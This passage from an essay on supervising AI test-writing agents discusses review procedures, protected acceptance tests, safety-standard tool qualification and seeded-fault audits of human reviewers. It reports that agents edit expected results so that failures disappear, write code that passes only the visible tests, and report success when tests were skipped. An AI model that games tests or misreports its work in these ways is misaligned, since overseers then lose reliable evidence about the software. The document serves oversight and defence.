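The agent's level can vary by task. It can run tests and group the failures unattended, since mistakes in these tasks are fairly easy to undo. Changing an expected result belongs at level 5, because a wrong change removes the failure that would have revealed the mistake.

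Occasional checks can also miss such a change. If an engineer reads one night's work in ten, chosen at random, there is a 90% chance that a single wrong repair happened on a night they didn't read. The repaired test passes from then on, so later results look normal. The engineer should review all test changes since the last check, even when reading the detailed results of only one run.

### A procedure for failing tests

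Before editing a failing test, the agent should report the expected result, the actual result and the sentence in the requirement that applies. A person then decides from the requirement whether the code or the test is wrong. If the requirement doesn't settle it, whoever owns the rule has to decide.

At five minutes per failure, this takes 50 minutes for ten failures a night, and the repairs wait until morning. The team can reduce the delay by letting the agent repair setup problems, such as a renamed button, as long as every assertion stays the same. A person should still approve changed expected results, deleted tests and skipped tests. Even a setup repair can hide a fault if it replaces a real service with a stand-in, so such replacements need approval too.

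Changes to old tests should also get their own review. In a pull request with 600 new lines, a reviewer can easily miss that `True` has become `False` in one old test. Putting the changes in a separate pull request makes them visible, but the new code may fail the old tests until the updated ones are merged. A separate commit within the same pull request avoids this and takes little effort. If a renamed function affects two hundred tests, a tool can filter out those whose assertions haven't changed.

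The agent should not be allowed to edit certain acceptance tests. An acceptance test checks whether the software meets a requirement from the user's point of view, for example that a customer who requests a 500-euro refund gets no money until a manager approves. The team can store these tests where the agent has no write permission, or have the build server restore the original files before each run.

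An agent that isn't allowed to edit existing tests should still be able to run them. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026), agents made successive changes to the same software without access to the tests from earlier tasks. At most 24% of the sequences that built on agents' own changes remained fully resolved through all three steps. The study recommends that agents run earlier tests before they declare a task done, so that they can repair any damage while it is still local. It did not test whether protecting those tests from edits helps.

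Agents can also write code that passes the visible tests without fixing the whole problem. In one case from the same study, a change fixed only the places that the tests checked, passed two rounds and then broke code that came later. A team might keep a few acceptance tests hidden for the final check, though the agent would then get that feedback later. All protected tests slow down legitimate changes, since a person has to update them when a rule such as the refund limit changes. That is a reason to protect perhaps ten tests of important rules and leave the other three hundred to the agent.

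For a sample of runs, an engineer should read the test runner's raw output, including skipped tests and warnings, and the commands that produced it. The engineer should pick most runs at random and add some in which the agent reported success after several repairs. If each run takes 15 minutes to read, reading one a week takes about 13 hours a year.

Software can help engineers choose which reports to read. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares an agent's claims with its records. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When they simply asked the same model to look for unfaithful claims, it found 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. The researchers judged both methods against their own labels. Such a tool can flag a report of "all tests passed" when three were skipped, but it would not flag a truthful report about a test that checks for the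 wrong result.

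## Accepting tests as evidence and measuring overreliance

Before the shop releases a new version of its refund system, someone has to decide whether the tests justify the release. Enoiu sees this as an assurance problem, because people may accept test results as evidence without enough scrutiny. A passing test supports a claim about the software only if the test is relevant to the claim and its expected result is sound. Someone also has to be able to defend the link between the result and the claim to a colleague or an auditor.

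### How one test weakens a release claim

Suppose the release report claims that the shop asks for approval exactly when a refund is 500 euros or more. The code still contains the old fault, but all twelve tests pass.

| Part of the claim | Evidence in the report | What the evidence is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds below 500 euros need no approval | Five tests pass | Good support |
| Refunds of exactly 500 euros need approval | "Boundary test: passed" | None, because the test expects no approval |
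| Refunds above 500 euros need approval | Six tests pass | Good support |

The claim is false if any of its three parts is false, so the eleven correct tests at other amounts can't make up for the wrong one at 500. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, draw arguments of this kind as diagrams in which a conclusion needs all of its supports. A manager might mistakenly think the evidence is 92% sound because eleven of the twelve tests are sound.

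The report would have been less misleading without the wrong test, because a careful reader could have noticed that nobody had tested exactly 500 euros.

Enoiu calls trusting such a report "evidence overreliance". A reader can misjudge a coverage figure in the same way. In one study that Chu and colleagues summarise, generated tests for a program called CRC_GEN executed every statement but contained no correct assertions.

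Leary, Hanuska and Brown (2026), in *TestMap*, point out that engineers must validate a generated test before they can use it to validate anything else. Their tool records what happens to each generated test in a C# project, including failures and repairs, and labels the outcome. A test that passes and improves a measure such as the mutation score is labelled "ValidatedEvidencePositive". As with the automatic checks discussed earlier, the wrong test at 500 euros would get this label, while the correct one would get "ValidationFailed". Leary and colleagues warn that their signals do not prove a test correct, and they keep failed tests because a failure may reveal a fault in the program, but a release manager who reads only the labels would miss both points.

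### What safety standards require

Developers of safety-critical software have to defend their evidence to outsiders. In aviation, they can follow the DO-178C standard, which sets more objectives the more harm a software failure could do. Its strictest level, A, is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and its lowest, E, has no objectives. In its guidance *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), the European regulator EASA accepts DO-178C as one way to show compliance.

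The standard seldom explains why meeting its objectives is enough, so Holloway and Graydon, who work at NASA, reconstructed the argument behind it for the US aviation authority. In their account, level B requires developers to meet ten objectives "with independence", including that the code complies with its detailed requirements. The checks on how thoroughly the tests cover the code must also be done with independence.

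They also found that the whole argument depends on the quality of the records that developers cite as evidence. DO-178C lists qualities these records should have, such as completeness and consistency, but does not always require developers to show that the records have them. A wrong expected result in a test record could therefore undermine an argument that looks complete.

The reasons behind the objectives were hard to recover afterwards. Committee members agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but often disagreed about why. A software team can expect the same difficulty with a generated suite, so when it accepts a test, it should record why the test supports a claim. The team can record most of this in the test design argument described earlier.

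Under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard, developers rate their confidence in each software tool. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials Ensuring Confidence in Your Software Tools* summarises the two ratings involved. Developers first decide whether a malfunction of the tool could affect safety. If it could, they rate their confidence that someone or something would prevent or detect the wrong output. If that confidence is high, the tool needs no qualification, which is a formal demonstration that it can be trusted for a particular use.

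For a test agent, much of that confidence would come from human review. A team might rate detection as "high" because an engineer approves every test, but the rating would be wrong if the engineer had stopped reading them. Overreliance can therefore invalidate the reason for leaving a tool unqualified, even when the tool and the written procedure stay the same.

Enoiu and Feldt note that ISO 26262 and EN 50128, a European railway standard, also tie testing techniques to safety integrity levels, which are based on how much risk the software has to control. EN 50716 succeeded EN 50128 in 2023.

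### Qualifying the agent or checking its output

Aviation developers face the same choice between qualifying a tool and checking its output. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a user-group paper that does not set official policy, explains that a tool needs qualification if it replaces or reduces a required activity and nobody verifies its output. A compiler usually doesn't need qualification because developers test the program it produces.

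DO-330, the companion standard on tools, defines five qualification levels. The table applies them to an agent that works on level A software and whose output nobody checks. Placing a test agent in these categories is an inference, since the standards date from 2011.

| What the agent does | Qualification level |
|---|---|
| Writes or repairs code that goes into the aircraft | TQL-1, with 76 objectives |
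| Verifies software, and its results justify dropping other work | TQL-4 |
| Verifies software and could miss an error, but no other work depends on it | TQL-5, with 14 objectives |

An agent that only writes tests belongs in the lower two rows, because it can miss an error but can't put one into the aircraft. If it also edits the code to make a test pass, it belongs in the top row, because a team should judge an agent by the more dangerous of its tasks.

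The Forum says that when a tool could miss an error, checking its output must also confirm the activity that the tool replaces. If the agent decided what to test, an engineer therefore has to check that decision as well as the tests. Pothon's *Dissimilar tools* explains that developers can combine reviews and analyses with automated checks by other tools.

A team does most of the work of qualifying a tool once and can then use the tool many times, but this works badly for a tool that keeps changing. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a tool that checks programs mathematically, describes what qualification under DO-330 would involve. The developers would need a document stating the tool's purpose and limits, a plan for verifying it, a process for handling anomalies, and controls to ensure that everyone uses the qualified version. They might have to qualify the tool again after each release that changes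 its capabilities.

A language model makes each of these steps harder. No one could verify a specification like "writes a correct test for any requirement", and the same request can produce different tests on different days. The vendor may also replace the model. EASA says developers should analyse the impact of changes such as a new tool version or a change in how they use a tool. A new prompt arguably belongs on that list.

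If an engineer inspects 300 randomly chosen tests, judges each one correctly and finds none faulty, the team can be 95% confident that the agent's fault rate is below 1%. At 12 minutes per test, the inspection takes 60 hours. The result applies only to that version of the model and that kind of work, so the team would have to repeat the inspection after a model update.

Most teams will do better to check the agent's output and then freeze it. Once an engineer has checked a test at 500 euros and stored it as an ordinary file, nobody has to trust the agent that wrote it. If the agent regenerates the test, the team has to check it again.

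### When one model writes the code and the tests

A model that writes both the code and its test may make the same mistake in both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misreads a refund limit in 10% of the programs it writes and in 10% of the tests. The code and the test are both wrong 1% of the time if the mistakes are independent, but 10% of the time if they always occur together, in which case the test never exposes a misread limit.

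This problem predates language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately so that if one version fails, the others can outvote it. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programmers at two universities implemented one specification without communicating. On a million random test cases, their programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Many of the faults involved the same geometric calculations.

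*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes such joint failures to ambiguous specifications, common design strategies and similar reasoning. It also notes that the usual measures of AI-written code, such as correctness and diversity, do not show whether two programs fail independently. For example, two solutions can look quite different and still treat 500 euros the same way.

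Konstantinou and colleagues attribute the weak tests in their experiment to a lack of independence between the code and the tests. Hiding the code from the model that writes the tests removes one source of dependence, but that model still has the same training and reads the same requirement as the model that wrote the code.

Aviation practice defines independence in terms of people. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1041 Independence Meaning for DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-0 Objective 5* (2024), the people who write a tool's verification cases at the two highest levels should not be the people who developed the tool. By analogy, an engineer who prompts one agent for the code and another for the tests has not made the tests independent in this sense. Another person should at least decide the expected results.

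Even partial independence is useful. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* also cites later work by Hatton, who found that several versions can improve reliability even though their failures are related. A team should use a second session or a second model when this takes little extra time or money, but it shouldn't multiply the two error rates and report the result as the risk.

### Who can answer for a generated suite

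EASA makes the applicant, the company seeking approval, responsible for doing the planned work and producing the evidence. The company can use an agent for some of this work but remains responsible for it. The shop has no such regulator for its refund rule, but it also needs a person who can answer for the test suite. Unclear ownership already makes some reviewers hesitate.

That person must be able to explain where an expected result came from, and must have the authority to stop a release and enough time to review the tests. If an engineer receives 300 generated tests one hour before a release, their signature only identifies someone to blame. The manager who set that schedule should be held accountable for the inadequate review.

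Different people can vouch for different parts of the evidence. The finance department can confirm that approval starts at 500 euros, and an engineer can confirm that the tests check this rule. The release manager then decides whether any remaining gaps are acceptable. Before signing, the team can pick three tests at random and ask the engineer what claim each one supports and what result would make them withdraw it. If the engineer has to ask the agent, the suite isn't ready to use as evidence.

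### Enoiu's proposed measures

To find out whether its engineers over-rely on an agent, a team has to measure their behaviour. Enoiu proposes five possible measures but does not define or test them. The middle column lists a possible way to count each one.

| Measure | What to count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims accepted | Wrong tests or reports that reviewers approve | Someone has to know which ones are wrong. Ordinary records contain only the mistakes that came to light. |
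| Outputs challenged | Tests that reviewers question | The count rises when the agent gets worse, and reviewers can inflate it with trivial comments. |
| Evidence inspected | Reviews in which someone opens the requirement or the log | Opening a document does not mean understanding it. |
| Human overrides | Agent decisions that people reverse | The count includes reversals of correct decisions. |
| Lost test goals detected | Goals that disappear when a suite changes and that someone notices | The team needs a list of the old goals, and losses may be too rare to give a reliable rate. |

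The number of wrong claims accepted is the closest measure of overreliance as defined here. Reviewers could bring it to zero by rejecting everything, so a team also has to count the sound tests they reject.

### A seeded-fault audit

A team can get both counts by giving reviewers tests whose quality it already knows. In this invented example, the team mixes 40 faulty tests with 200 sound ones and asks its reviewers to accept or reject each. It repeats the audit six months later with new tests of similar difficulty.

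| | First audit | Later audit |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty tests rejected, of 40 | 22 (55%) | 12 (30%) |
| Sound tests rejected, of 200 | 20 (10%) | 6 (3%) |
| Wrong decisions in total | 38 | 34 |

Reviewers now accept 28 faulty tests instead of 18, even though they make fewer wrong decisions in total. A manager who looked only at overall accuracy would think review had improved.

Signal detection theory can show whether they have become worse at telling faulty tests from sound ones or just more reluctant to reject. It assumes that each test makes a reviewer suspicious to some degree, and that faulty tests cause more suspicion on average. The reviewer rejects a test when the suspicion passes a threshold. The theory describes this with two numbers:

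- d′ (sensitivity) is the distance between the average suspicion for faulty and for sound tests, in standard deviations. At zero, the reviewer can't tell them apart.
- c (the threshold) is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer rejects, measured from the midpoint between the two averages. A higher value means that the reviewer accepts more tests of both kinds.

The calculation uses H, the share of faulty tests rejected, and F, the share of sound tests rejected. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and smaller shares give negative values.

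```
d' = z(H) - z(F)
c  = -(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

First audit:  z(0.55) =  0.13    z(0.10) = -1.28
              d' = 1.41          c = 0.58

Later audit:  z(0.30) = -0.52    z(0.03) = -1.88
              d' = 1.36          c = 1.20
```

Sensitivity barely changed, while the threshold for rejecting a test doubled. On this reading, the reviewers can still tell faulty tests from sound ones about as well as before, but they need to be much more suspicious of a test before they reject it. If they had instead become worse at telling the tests apart, they would have rejected fewer faulty tests and more sound ones. For example, rejecting 17 faulty tests and 34 sound ones would give a d′ of 0.77 and leave c at about 0.57.

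The two problems need different remedies. If reviewers notice suspicious tests but let them through, managers could show them which faulty tests they accepted, give them time for review, and make it easy to send a test back. More training in boundary values would do little for these reviewers. Reviewers whose sensitivity had fallen would need better information, such as the relevant requirement next to each expected result, or simpler tests.

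A higher threshold is not always a mistake. The best threshold depends on how common faulty tests are and how much each error costs:

```
best c = ln((sound tests / faulty tests) x (cost of a needless rejection / cost of a missed fault)) / d'
```

Suppose 5% of the agent's tests in daily work are faulty, which means 19 sound tests for each faulty one. A missed fault wastes ten hours, as in the earlier example, and a needless rejection wastes one. With a d′ of 1.4, the best threshold is ln(1.9) / 1.4, or about 0.46. The reviewers started close to this value and moved away from it. If missed faults wasted much less time, the later threshold could be better.

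Forty faulty tests are also too few for a precise estimate. If every decision is independent, the 95% interval for the rise in c is roughly 0.3 to 1.0, and the interval for the change in d′ runs from a fall of about 0.75 to a rise of about 0.65. The audit provides good evidence that reviewers became more lenient, but it can't rule out a moderate loss of ability.

Another possibility is that reviewers approved half the tests unread and judged the rest as they did in the first audit. They would then reject about 11 faulty tests and 10 sound ones, which is close enough to the later audit's 12 and 6 for chance to explain the difference. The team would need to know whether reviewers opened each test and its requirement, so Enoiu's measure of evidence inspection is useful alongside the audit. Results for individual reviewers would also help, since an average can hide one person who approves everything.

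### An experiment on test agents

An audit like this measures how well people review tests but doesn't show whether the agent caused their errors. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* reports that there is little research on how developers understand generated expected results, and its experiment covered single assertions. A direct test of overreliance would follow engineers as they design a whole test suite.

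Enoiu recommends studying both open-source and industrial software, in versions with known faults that occurred naturally. Researchers could give engineers such a program with its requirements and assign them at random to three groups:

| Group | Task | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Review and complete an agent's suite of 24 tests, four of them faulty, with two important test goals missing | How often engineers accept wrong tests and overlook missing ones |
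| Guided check | Do the same, but compare every test with the requirement before accepting it | Which errors a reasonable check reveals |
| No agent | Design the suite from the requirement alone | Which test goals engineers think of unaided |

The guided group is needed because accepting a wrong test counts as overreliance only if a reasonable check would have exposed it. If the ordinary group accepted 60% of the faulty tests and the guided group 15%, the 45-percentage-point difference would be a fair estimate of overreliance. The remaining 15% would be faults that even careful engineers miss. If 40% of the engineers without an agent tested split refunds but only 10% of those with one added such a test, the agent's list probably made them overlook it.

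The researchers should also run every finished suite on the faulty program and its corrected version. Engineers with an agent might accept more wrong tests and still find more faults, because the agent could save them enough time to test more. To separate reliance on agents from reliance on any finished work, the researchers could give some participants the same suite but name a colleague as its author.

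Such a study need not be very large. Telling a 55% detection rate from a 30% one with the usual 80% statistical power takes about 58 independent judgements of faulty tests per group. If each engineer judged four faulty tests, that would mean 15 engineers per group, but one person's judgements tend to resemble each other, so 30 per group would be safer. To show habituation, the study would need participants to work with the agent for weeks rather than a single afternoon.

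### Limits of seeding faults at work

Seeding faults in a real workplace creates risks that a laboratory study avoids. A faulty test could end up in the product's suite and mask a real fault, or another agent could copy its expected result into new tests. The team should run the audit in a separate copy of the project, keep a list of every planted test, and have the build server block them.

The audit also involves deception. Managers can reduce this by telling reviewers in advance that audits happen, but not when, and explaining what happens to the results. Reviewers who know that a missed fault could affect their pay have a good reason to reject anything doubtful, which would change the behaviour the audit is meant to measure. Showing individual results only to the person concerned, and team results to everyone else, is fairer and probably more informative.

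Each audit of 240 tests takes 48 hours of review at 12 minutes per test, and someone must first confirm that the 200 "sound" tests are sound. One test in six is faulty in this audit, compared with one in twenty in the example of daily work, so reviewers may look harder than usual as they keep finding faults. A small team could instead mix two or three planted tests into each week's reviews and add up the results over a year, though by then the agent will probably have changed.
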